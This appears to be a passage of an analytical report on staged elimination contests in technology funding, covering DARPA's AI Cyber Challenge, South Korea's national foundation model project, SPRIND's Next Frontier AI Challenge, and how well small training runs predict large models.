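DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, such as a proof, a patch or an assessment of a bug report. The systems spent $359,000 in total, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That implies about 2,400 successful tasks, many of them evidently repeats. The total works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws the systems found. This includes the cost of seven systems searching the same code, but not the cost of building them. Team Atlanta spent about $263 per point, Trail of Bits $181 and Theori $151, according to calculations in Semiconductor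 Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*.

#### Good techniques behind low scores

The final lasted about 143 hours, and reliability strongly affected the results. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped working partway through, and Lacrosse's crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

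The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, had the second-highest score for proving flaws but earned only 14.2 points for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them. On the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), project manager Jeff Diecks describes what appears to be the same problem, saying that the team was among the best at generating patches but "didn't get credit for all their great work". If DARPA had kept only the winner's code, the team's work might have been lost.

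#### After the release

The rules required every finalist to release its semifinal and final systems as open-source software within two weeks of the final. Four teams did so on the day DARPA announced the results, and the others did so later.

At first, outsiders could hardly use the systems because they relied on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which the organizers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines, and it was hard to connect one system's flaw finder to another's patcher. Four other teams had released standalone versions or instructions for running their systems locally, but more than half a year after the final, Chin and colleagues still judged all seven systems largely unusable outside their original teams.

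They therefore built a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, and moved three of Team Atlanta's flaw finders into it. The move took a little over eight person-days. Several of these researchers came from Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, so people unfamiliar with the code would probably need longer. On one 32-core machine, with a language-model budget of $50 per project, the adapted system found 10 previously unknown flaws in eight projects.

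By 2026 lower-placed teams were finding flaws in widely used software. Woeste reports these results:

| Team | Place in the final | Flaws found since | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 4 | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, including 36 patched |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 12 in or around the Linux kernel, 10 elsewhere | Not given |

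The counts show that a low place in the final was a poor reason to discard a system. They don't show which system is best, because the teams chose their own targets and put in different amounts of effort. OpenSSF now hosts both OSS-CRS and the fourth-placed team's system.

Combining systems may be more useful than choosing among them. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that researchers reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test. Collecting patches from several systems and selecting the one most likely to be correct worked at least as well as using the best single system.

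Some of the expertise has moved to industry. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, now also works for Microsoft and described the company's search for flaws in Windows and Linux in *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (2026). Cen Zhang, the first author of the contest study, also works there. Zhang reports in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2026) that Linux developers had accepted 38 fixes resulting from Microsoft's work. Both come from the winning side, so a funder can't assume that industry will also hire people from the losing teams.

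The released systems also face much stronger competition. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *A thousand fewer paths to root* that its own system had validated and generated patches for 948 flaws in Linux in one run, for $1.2 million, about $1,300 each. In a fast-moving field, a dropped team's work can lose much of its value if no one can use it for half a year. OSS-CRS reduces this problem by letting users switch to a newer language model without rewriting a system's code.

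### What a program must arrange beforehand

An agency has the most leverage before it hands out money. DARPA required teams to release their code openly as a condition of accepting the semifinal prize and competing in the final, and it reserved the right to publish a finalist's code itself if the team did not. If it had asked only after the final, the losing teams would have had little reason to agree.

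The rule didn't cover the 35 teams that DARPA dropped at the semifinal, and small businesses could keep their first $1 million without releasing anything if they went no further. It also exempted third-party commercial products and technology that a team had owned before the contest. These exemptions probably made it easier for companies to enter, but a released system may not run without the exempt parts.

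Code also has to work outside the contest. An agency could hold back part of a prize until an engineer from outside the team has installed the system on an ordinary machine and run it on a new problem. This test would be cheap compared with the $29.5 million in planned prizes, judging by the eight days that Team Atlanta's flaw finders needed. If the teams use common interfaces from the start, others can combine their components.

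A record of why a system failed can be as useful as the system. Zhang and colleagues had the finalists' code and the contest's logs, but often couldn't tell why a system had missed a particular flaw, because DARPA had designed the logs for live scoring and monitoring. They recommend recording intermediate results and decisions for later study. For hardware, the equivalent would be to keep test records and failed parts, and to pay the dropped team for a few weeks to explain them.

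Someone must then maintain the work. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in real software, and OpenSSF set up a group where the former rivals present their work to one another. OpenSSF had advised the organizers but, to keep the contest fair, had no contact with the teams until after the final. It therefore spent the following months getting to know them. A program could name such a host at the start and have it prepare common standards while the teams compete.

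### Arguments against paying losers

Paying a team after it loses can weaken its reason to win. If first place is worth $10 million and second place nothing, the full $10 million depends on the result, but a $4 million contract for the loser reduces that to $6 million. Bhattacharya's simulations of Navy contests support this concern, since giving the winner a somewhat larger share of the gains increased the contests' value. DARPA largely avoided the problem in the AI Cyber Challenge. The four teams that finished below third place had each earned $2 million in the semifinal and received nothing more for their places in the final.

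Funding dropped teams also uses money that the winner might need for the next phase, or that could go to a new team with a better idea. Most dropped work may not be worth preserving, and engineers on the winning team would have to spend time reading about it to find out.

Follow-on contracts carry a further risk of favoritism. Officials who have worked with a company for years may want to keep it in business, and without competing bids they have little to compare its price with. Tacit Blue turned out well, but people are more likely to remember and write about successes than about consolation contracts that led nowhere, so this one case is weak evidence of how often such contracts succeed.

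Compulsory disclosure can also keep good teams away. A company with valuable technology may stay out of a contest if losing means giving its work to competitors. Published security tools can also help attackers find flaws before anyone fixes them.

These objections are strongest against payments for simply taking part. They are weaker if the agency buys something specific, such as working code, a set of measurements or a month of the engineers' time, at a price low enough that every team would still much rather win. A larger contract, like Northrop's, should go only to a team that has a skill the winner lacks and a different problem to apply it to.

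## Staged cuts among AI developers in South Korea and Europe

Two public programs now use staged cuts to choose among developers of large AI models. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT started one in June 2025 and has cut teams twice. SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams for the other in July 2026. The Korean teams are all building general-purpose language models, which makes them fairly easy to compare. SPRIND's teams are harder to judge because the agency looked for teams that want to move beyond today's models.

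### South Korea's foundation model project

A *foundation model* is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Korean government wanted domestic models that could rival American and Chinese ones. It set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The comparison is with models from the previous six months (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*), so the target rises whenever foreign developers improve.

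The ministry chose five consortia and gave them data and access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips for training AI models. It planned to cut teams in three evaluations and support the last two until the end of 2027. This is a ranking rule, but the ministry did not follow it at the first cut.

| Evaluation | Teams evaluated | Planned survivors | Actual survivors | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
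| January 2026 | LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, Upstage | 4 | 3 | Naver Cloud, NC AI |
| August 2026 | LG AI Research, Motif Technologies, SK Telecom, Upstage | 3 | 3 | Motif Technologies |
| February 2027 (planned) | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | 2 | – | – |

Both evaluations so far gave up to 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), 35 for experts' ratings and 25 for users' ratings.

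### January 2026: two teams out instead of one

LG AI Research led the first evaluation with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs. Another 49 people who work with AI, including startup founders, tried websites built on the models and gave LG full marks.

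The benchmarks had three parts. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government agency, ran its own tests for 10 points, and 13 widely used public tests counted for 20. The last 10 points came from tests agreed with each consortium to suit its aims, and LG and Upstage both got full marks on these. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the ministry had checked that the separate tests favored nobody. But they share a weakness with ARPA's 1976 speech tests, in which each institution worked on a task of its own choosing.

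Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs South Korea's best-known web portal, was eliminated for failing to meet a separate requirement. The ministry required teams to train their models from scratch, starting from newly initialized *weights*, the learned settings that determine how a model processes information. Naver Cloud had used open-source encoders, which convert video and sound into a form the model can use, and had kept their existing weights. This broke the project's originality rule, although the encoders' license allowed it.

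Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was a minor share of the work. The ministry disregarded this explanation because Naver gave it after the evaluation had begun, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Ryu said that the guidelines contained examples and that, as far as he knew, Naver had never asked about the encoders. But he promised more detailed guidelines for the next phase on what "from scratch" means, which suggests that the first version was not fully clear.

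The ministry combined a ranking with a pass/fail rule, which eliminated one more team than planned. The ministry presumably cut NC AI for its low score. It published LG's results but withheld most of the other teams' scores, saying that publication could harm the companies.

### A second chance that large companies refused

With only three teams left, the ministry invited applications for a fourth place. Naver Cloud and NC AI could reapply, and companies that were not among the original five could also apply. Within days, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, a large internet company, said they were not considering applying.

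The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) gives the industry's reasons. The dispute over originality had already hurt the project's reputation. A company that joined late would have to catch up with three rivals that had worked on the project since 2025, and take engineers off improving its own products. Small companies had more to gain, because access to so many GPUs is rare in South Korea, and even a team that the ministry later dropped could have used them for several months.

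Motif Technologies, a startup that had failed to win one of the original places, took the fourth place. The ministry promised it as much time and as many GPUs as the other three, but let them start first so that the rented chips would not sit idle.

DARPA benefited from admitting latecomers such as Lockheed and Stanford, and Motif also did well, at least on one prominent measure. But the refusals show that established companies may not return after a public defeat, even if an agency reopens the competition.

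### August 2026: the benchmark leader goes out

The *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (AAII) combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding into one score. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model scored 47 in August 2026, ranking tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. On August 18 the ministry dropped Motif and kept the other three.

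The ministry first published only averages and the gaps between the best and worst teams. It released more detailed scores nine days later, after Motif objected. The totals below come from a column by 이 (2026), *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, and the index scores from Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026).

| Team | AAII score | Total points |
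|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 |

Motif ranked first on benchmarks but last in both the expert and user evaluations (선, 2026, *과기부, 독파모 2차 평가 점수 공개···SKT 70.6점 1위*).

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average | Gap between best and worst | Motif's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 | First |
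| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 | Last |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 | Last |

Motif's large lead on the AAII added little to its total score. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and NIA's tests of Korean language, safety and reliability counted for the other 15. If the ministry simply scaled the 100-point index down to 25 points, Motif's 16-point lead over LG became 4 points, and its 10-point lead over Upstage became 2.5.

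#### How much did the users decide?

Reports differ on which part of the evaluation most affected who advanced. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) concludes that the user ratings had the greatest effect. Ryu told reporters that no single part had been decisive. Asia Business Daily credits the experts and users jointly.

The published figures favor Money Today's reading. If Motif had matched the best expert score, it would have gained 2.4 points, for a total of 68.2, and still been eliminated in fourth place. If it had matched the best user score instead, it would have gained 5 points, for a total of 70.8, and moved from last place to first.

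The users were split into 49 professionals, who could give up to 15 points, and a panel of the public, new in this phase, which accounted for the other 10 points. About 1,400 people applied to join the panel, the ministry drew 200 at random, and 185 took part. According to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, Ryu said that the public's votes did not change the result. If he is right, the 49 professionals had much of the influence.

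The ministry's explanations also suggest that the evaluation rewarded more than the model itself. It praised Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum and for working with a Korean chip company, and SK Telecom for using its model in large commercial services. Motif is a small research company and has no comparable businesses to connect its model to. Rewarding such uses makes sense if the aim is to get Korean AI into Korean industry, but they are weak evidence of which team could build the most capable model.

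#### What outsiders can't check

Anyone with access to the four models can rerun the public benchmarks, but nobody can repeat the experts' and users' ratings under the same conditions. 서울신문's *공정성 논란 휩싸인 독파모… 과기정통부, 모티프 이의제기에 세부점수 공개* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the raters knew whose model they were using. This matters because people may rate a familiar brand more generously than a startup they have never heard of.

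The size of the error in the totals is also unknown. If a different set of judges would typically have changed each team's total by two points, Motif's 3.2-point deficit to LG would have about a 13% chance of being in the wrong direction. That risk is tolerable for one cut, but the same error would make the next cut much less reliable. LG was only 0.9 points behind Upstage, and that gap would have a 38% chance of being in the wrong direction.

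A lead in one phase was a poor guide to the next. LG led every part of the January evaluation, then finished third in August with the lowest AAII score of the four teams. If the ministry had cut to two teams in August, it would have eliminated LG by less than a point. The models and some of the tests had changed between the two evaluations, so LG's drop in rank isn't all error.

#### Did Motif train for the test?

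Before the cut, people in the industry suspected one of the teams, Motif, of *benchmaxing*, or tuning a model to do well on particular tests. *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"* (서, 2026) reports that AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas on benchmarks and supplies data to improve them, called itself the "sole data partner" for Motif's model. Two of the tests on which AfterQuery advertised Motif's results were part of the AAII at the time.

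Motif's chief executive said the company had bought varied examples of *agent* tasks, in which a model carries out a job in several steps, because a useful model must be able to do them. He said the better scores came from better performance. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, to investigate, which found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting. The ministry made no deduction.

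The two explanations are hard to separate, because the same data can improve both a test score and real work. AfterQuery had reportedly also approached other teams in the project. A quarter of the points depended on a public index with known components, so any team had a reason to accept. Motif's poor user ratings could mean that its index score overstated the model's usefulness, or that users preferred the polished services of larger companies.

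Motif accepted its elimination, then filed a formal objection nine days later. It asked for the detailed scores and a new review, but said it would not take part in the third phase, according to *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026). Its reputation as a model developer was probably more at stake than the GPUs. The ministry dismissed the objection in September.

#### Proposals for the last evaluation

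*독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collects suggestions from researchers and industry. Several wanted a wider range of benchmarks, so that tuning a model for one would help less. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using a foreign index such as the AAII only as a pass mark or for 20% to 30% of the score. The August weight was already 25%, so his proposal would change little unless the ministry chose the pass mark.

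His other suggestion, which would change more, is that the ministry measure usability with figures that others can reproduce, such as response time, the cost of running the model and how well it works with other software. Another contributor pointed out that a user's impression depends on the website and tools around a model. He asked the ministry to record which version and system each person had tried, so that somebody could check the result later. Both ideas would let outsiders verify more of the score.

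The ministry has been discussing the criteria with the three remaining companies, and Ryu said it would ask them to sign a statement confirming that they understood the final version. This may prevent another argument like Naver's, but it won't help if the test can't separate three nearly equal teams.

### The ministry's doubts about dividing its money

No Korean team came near the target of 95% of the best foreign model's score on the AAII. That model scored 63 in August, so a team needed about 60 (Money Today puts the figure at more than 57). Motif scored 47, or 75% of the leading score, and the three teams that advanced scored between 49% and 59% of it. Ryu said the gap had narrowed since the first phase, but the ministry would have had to drop all four teams if it had treated its target as a minimum.

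The most obvious cause of this shortfall is that none of the teams had anything like the computing power of the leading American companies. In the third phase the ministry is giving each team about 1,000 GPUs, up from 768 in the second, at a cost of about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months, or 120 billion won for all three. Early in the third phase, the project had used about 200 billion won, according to the headline of 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026).

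The ministry began to reconsider the design after April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. It asked companies and experts whether more GPUs under the same competitive format would let Korean teams catch up. The companies and experts agreed that the country had to concentrate its resources instead of spreading them, Ryu said in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The companies had a stake in the answer, as each may have expected to receive the concentrated resources itself.

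His superior, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon, took a different view of the existing project. *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* (서, 2026) quotes a post in which he explained that the government had very few GPUs to give when it planned the competition. Now that it had more, he argued, officials should focus less on eliminating teams and more on developing a larger number of promising ones. The two positions are compatible if the government supports many teams with modest models and one group with a very large one, which is roughly what it has proposed.

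#### A separate frontier program

In September 2026 the government proposed a second program to build *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. It plans to invest about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for equity and to require a similar sum from private investors. That is more than 20 times what the first project had used by then. Ryu called it unrealistic to match the richest American companies and suggested aiming for the level of China's best open models.

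*과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) describes a budget plan that sets aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 next-generation Nvidia GPUs, 800 billion for training data and 25 billion for talent. These items total about 4.68 trillion won.

If the ministry had given all the third-phase GPUs to one team, that team would have had 3,000 instead of 1,000. If one group gets all 10,000 GPUs in the new program, it will have ten times as many as a current team, and each will be faster. Giving all the GPUs to one team accounts for a factor of three in that increase, and the larger budget accounts for at least another factor of three. The competition slowed the leading team, but a single team with the project's whole budget would still have been short of chips.

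Nelson's argument for parallel teams depends on a cheap early phase and an expensive later one. Within the foundation model project, the cost per team rises by only about a third from the second phase to the third, so each cut saves little. The project looks more favorable if it serves to pick a builder for the frontier program, because that next phase costs over 100 times as much as a team's current support, and comparing three teams first is cheap relative to that.

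The ministry will consider the February results when it chooses where to invest, but the two finalists won't enter the frontier program automatically, and other companies may apply. Ryu said the finalists could legitimately expect some advantage, but that this should not distort how the government uses the money. In October, officials had not yet decided whether to set up a special company, who would lead it, or whether to admit foreign investors. The state-owned Korea Development Bank must also review the investment.

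The ministry aimed to open the frontier competition as soon as parliament approved the budget in December, two months before the final cut in the first project. One of the project's expert judges criticized this sequence as confusing for the companies. They have to prepare a bid for the larger program without knowing whether they will be finalists in the smaller one, or what being a finalist is worth.

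Parliament passed the 2027 budget on December 2. It includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent to begin developing a top-level Korean model (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). The September plan listed the same purposes, so this is probably the plan's frontier money, with the amount slightly changed or rounded differently.

#### Objections to the change of course

In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the country needs both programs. He says that if the frontier effort succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably use its model and ignore those of the older project. Bae responds that industry often needs a smaller model that is cheap, fast and secure. Both could be right, depending on how much the frontier model costs to run.

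Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University objected that the first project had also set out to build a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." The new program could miss its target for the same reason. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that circumstances had changed, because American and Chinese AI was already advancing quickly in 2025.

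Ryu's defense is that the ministry always described the project as a game with a moving target and said it would adjust the goals and tests at each phase. A fixed standard from mid-2025 would have been out of date within a year. But companies assign staff and money based on announced rules, and those that chose not to enter in 2025 might have entered if they had known the project could lead to a program more than 20 times as large.

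It is also hard to reconstruct how the government reached its decision. Bae told a parliamentary audit in October that he had proposed the frontier program himself and discussed it with the president's office and the finance authorities. *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026) reports that when a lawmaker asked for the records, Bae replied that officials had not yet written up some of the minutes. DARPA's program managers can also make large choices that outsiders can't check, but they rarely redirect billions of dollars.

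### SPRIND's Next Frontier AI Challenge

SPRIND wants to create at least three European laboratories that can compete at the frontier. In its call for applications, *THE VISION* (2026), it asked for new model architectures, new training methods, unfamiliar kinds of data and systems of many cooperating agents, and excluded incremental improvements to existing designs. To qualify, a team had to present an approach that promised to be at least ten times better on at least one important measure, such as the amount of data or energy a model needs, or its ability to keep learning.

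In July 2026 SPRIND chose ten teams after receiving applications from more than 30 countries. Three are based in Germany, two each in Britain, France and Switzerland, and one in Italy. Some are university spinouts, and several founders have worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Hugging Face. SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026) describes the approaches:

- *world models* for robots, which let a machine predict what will happen around it
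- algorithms that invent industrial hardware
- models that work directly on live measurements from machines and other physical systems
- systems that go on learning from every interaction instead of stopping when their training ends
- automated scientific discovery
- models trained on the weights of other neural networks instead of text or images, to make language models more efficient.

The challenge lasts 24 months and has three stages. SPRIND takes no shares in the companies. The table shows the case in which SPRIND fills every place and pays each team the maximum.

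| Stage | Teams | Funding per team (€ million) | Stage total (€ million) | Teams then dropped | Total paid to those teams (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 48 | 3 | 33 |
| 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 46.5 | – | – |
| Total | | | 124.5 | 7 | 45 |

The total matches the €125 million that SPRIND announced. Each of the three winners receives €26.5 million, and the seven other teams receive €45 million between them, so 36% of the money goes to teams that SPRIND later drops. Funding per team rises less than threefold from the first stage to the second and less than twofold from the second to the third. The cost per company rose much more steeply in DARPA's supercomputer program, where 9% of the money went to companies that were later dropped.

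Much of SPRIND's 36% pays for the second stage. A team eliminated after that stage has received €11 million, nearly four times as much as one eliminated after the first. SPRIND could have lowered the share by keeping only four teams in the second stage, but it would have had to drop six of ten radical ideas based on one short stage.

The share will shrink if the winners raise enough money for a large laboratory. SPRIND intends to help each of them seek up to €1 billion from public and private investors. If all three raised that much, the €45 million would be 1.4% of the total. SPRIND's adviser Johannes Otterbach calls the €125 million "a launchpad, not the endgame". Investors are supposed to pay for the later phase, which would be much more expensive than the challenge.

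#### The jury's problem

An international jury chose the teams and will decide after each stage which continue. SPRIND describes the jurors as leading researchers, company founders, investors and veterans of frontier laboratories, but its announcements don't name them. At most six teams can enter the second stage and at most three the third, so the jury can keep fewer if too few have made progress. If the stages are equally long, the first decision will come in about March 2027.

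The jury can't use one benchmark for all ten teams. It may have to decide whether a robot model that needs a tenth of the usual data is more promising than a system that learns continuously but can't yet do much. The tenfold rule helps only a little, because each team could choose its own measure, and a large improvement on one measure may come with a loss on others, such as a model that uses a tenth of the energy but makes many more mistakes.

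DARPA's quantum examiners face the same difficulty, but they can pass every company that convinces them if the budget allows. SPRIND's jury must drop at least four of its ten teams, even if all of them do what they promised.

Some of SPRIND's jurors come from the laboratories whose methods the teams hope to surpass. These jurors know well what has been tried and why it failed, but they could also share assumptions about what can work. ARPA-E's managers favored proposals that had at least one enthusiastic reviewer. SPRIND's jury could similarly protect unusual ideas by reserving one place for a team that a single juror strongly supports.

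### Similar models and different paradigms

South Korea's originality rule and SPRIND's tenfold rule both require something new, but they have opposite effects on variety. A Korean team could satisfy the ministry by rebuilding a familiar kind of model from scratch. The rule protects the country from depending on foreign components, but each team has to train parts that it could have downloaded. SPRIND's teams may use existing components as long as the central idea is different.

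As a result, the Korean teams' approaches are much more correlated. All of them bet that a language model trained on about a thousand GPUs could get close to the leaders, and all fell short on the AAII. Cutting from five teams to two can identify the best-run effort, but it can't correct a mistake that every team shares. SPRIND's teams share fewer such risks, though all ten would suffer if today's methods kept improving faster than any alternative.

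The Korean program has better tests. The earlier formulas can show how this balances the lack of variety. As before, ρ is the correlation between teams' results. Here r is the correlation between the test and the part of the results that differs from team to team. If the funder keeps the top scorer, the expected gain over an average team is

r · σ · √(1 − ρ) · e(n)

Choosing among five similar teams (ρ = 0.8) with good benchmarks (r = 0.8) would give a gain of 0.42σ. Choosing among ten very different teams (ρ = 0.2) with a weak test (r = 0.3) would give 0.41σ. These numbers are guesses, but they show that a varied field can lose its whole advantage if the judges can barely tell which idea is best. SPRIND has a further advantage because radical ideas vary more in value than similar language models do, so its σ may be several times as large.

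A wrongful cut could also do more damage in SPRIND's challenge than in South Korea. Motif's model already exists, and the company says it will keep developing models, so the country loses little of what Motif had built by August. An early idea that SPRIND drops may have only a small demonstration and a few people who believe in it. Its best protection is private money, which SPRIND encourages teams to raise before, during and after the challenge, so a team the jury rejects may still find an investor.

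Public elimination can make that harder. An industry official told Nam that people had worried from the start of the Korean project that companies cut from it would seem to lack technical ability. Large companies such as Naver can withstand this, but a startup with one product and no revenue may not survive it. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University argued that the Korean government should treat the losers' abilities as a national resource. Ryu has said that Motif may apply to other government programs but that special help for it would be inappropriate. DARPA was more active after the stealth contest, when it gave Northrop a new problem to work on.

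The two programs also differ in how much of the task a team can attempt with public money. A Korean team gets GPUs worth about 40 billion won in half a year, roughly as much as a SPRIND winner receives in two years. With €3 million, a first-stage team in Europe can test an idea on a small scale but can't show that it works in a very large model. SPRIND's jury will therefore have to judge whether results will hold in larger models, which the Korean ministry can partly check by testing the finished models.

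## Applying the method to rival approaches to frontier AI

A government or group of governments choosing among rival ways of building frontier AI would have to rely on small early trials, as SPRIND's jury will. The rivals might be architectures (designs for the neural network), training methods or ways of making models safe. DARPA's method suits this choice if early trials are cheap and informative, the approaches really differ, the tests are sound and the best teams stay in the program.

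### Do small training runs predict large ones?

Developers compare language models by their *loss*, the average error in predicting text. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to small models, that predicts how the loss falls as models grow. The most common form is

loss = ε + a / N^α + b / D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), D is the amount of training text, and researchers estimate the other constants from the small runs. The constant ε is the loss that would remain however large the model became.

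Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If N and D grow in proportion, a model with ten times as many parameters takes 100 times as much compute to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. An early phase can therefore be far cheaper, relative to the final product, than in DARPA's aircraft and supercomputer programs.

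Small models are very sensitive to *hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how fast the model adjusts its weights. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a law. With 64 they could, but it predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. A team with an unfamiliar architecture might therefore look weak only because nobody has found good settings for it yet. Harpy similarly had an advantage over Hearsay-II in 1976 because its builders had tested and adjusted it much more. A funder should give every team enough computing time to tune its models thoroughly.

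The fitted laws held for models up to about ten times larger. Beyond that, the predictions depended mainly on ε, and estimates of ε varied widely from sample to sample. The researchers had this problem when they compared two places to put normalization layers, which keep a network's internal signals in a stable range. The arrangement that is now standard did better at the sizes they tested. From the same measurements, they forecast that the other arrangement would eventually overtake it if each had its own ε, but never would if both shared one.

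Some approaches also gain more from scale than others. The *transformer*, the architecture behind most of today's language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated the gap at about 77 times for models of the size developers were training in 2017. A small trial would have picked the right winner but greatly understated its lead. If immature software had made the transformer ten times as expensive to train, it would have lost the small trial and won the larger one. Most of the other innovations they tested less than doubled efficiency, and those they checked at several sizes helped about equally at each. Small trials are therefore safer for choosing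 among versions of one design than among different designs.

They also save less money in *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the team's own method closely predicted its result at 100,000, but that forecast covered only a doubling, for a method the team already knew to be stable. Individual trials took up to 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the 100,000-hour run.

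Comparisons become harder when teams use different training data, because two models with the same loss may then have different abilities. Researchers have tested whether small models can pick the best data for a large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models with standard settings agreed only modestly with large ones about which data was best, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Lower learning rates raised it above 0.92. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections of text and found that, with the same amount of computing, eight methods based on scaling laws did no better than ranking the collections with small models of one size. Predicting particular skills is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance on a task closely followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the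 time.

Despite these limits, a funder has to rely on small trials, because most of the money is spent before the final training run starts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. The shares at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If an agency funded two such teams until just before their final runs and then dropped one, it would save less than a quarter of that team's computing costs.

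### How different are today's approaches?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be enough to change this.

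*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Likely causes include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and the shared transformer design. But the figures overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

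Correlated answers also don't imply correlated research results, because two teams' current models may miss the same questions even though only one team has a new idea that will work. The studies mainly show that a funder shouldn't count different company names or architectures as variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how the models behave, which a funder could do by comparing the test questions each one gets wrong.

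*Diffusion language models* start with masked text and fill in several tokens (words or parts of words) at once, while ordinary language models write one token after another. This can make diffusion models several times faster to use. However, an influential study estimated that they need 16 times as much computation to train, which made the approach look hopeless at large scale.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this figure. They got a gap of 17.8x with the old scoring method, which assumed that the model filled in words in random order. Models never do this in use, and when the same models were scored in the order actually used, the gap fell to 12.8x. Newer designs that write in blocks reduced it to 7.8x with 32-token blocks and 3.0x with 4-token blocks.

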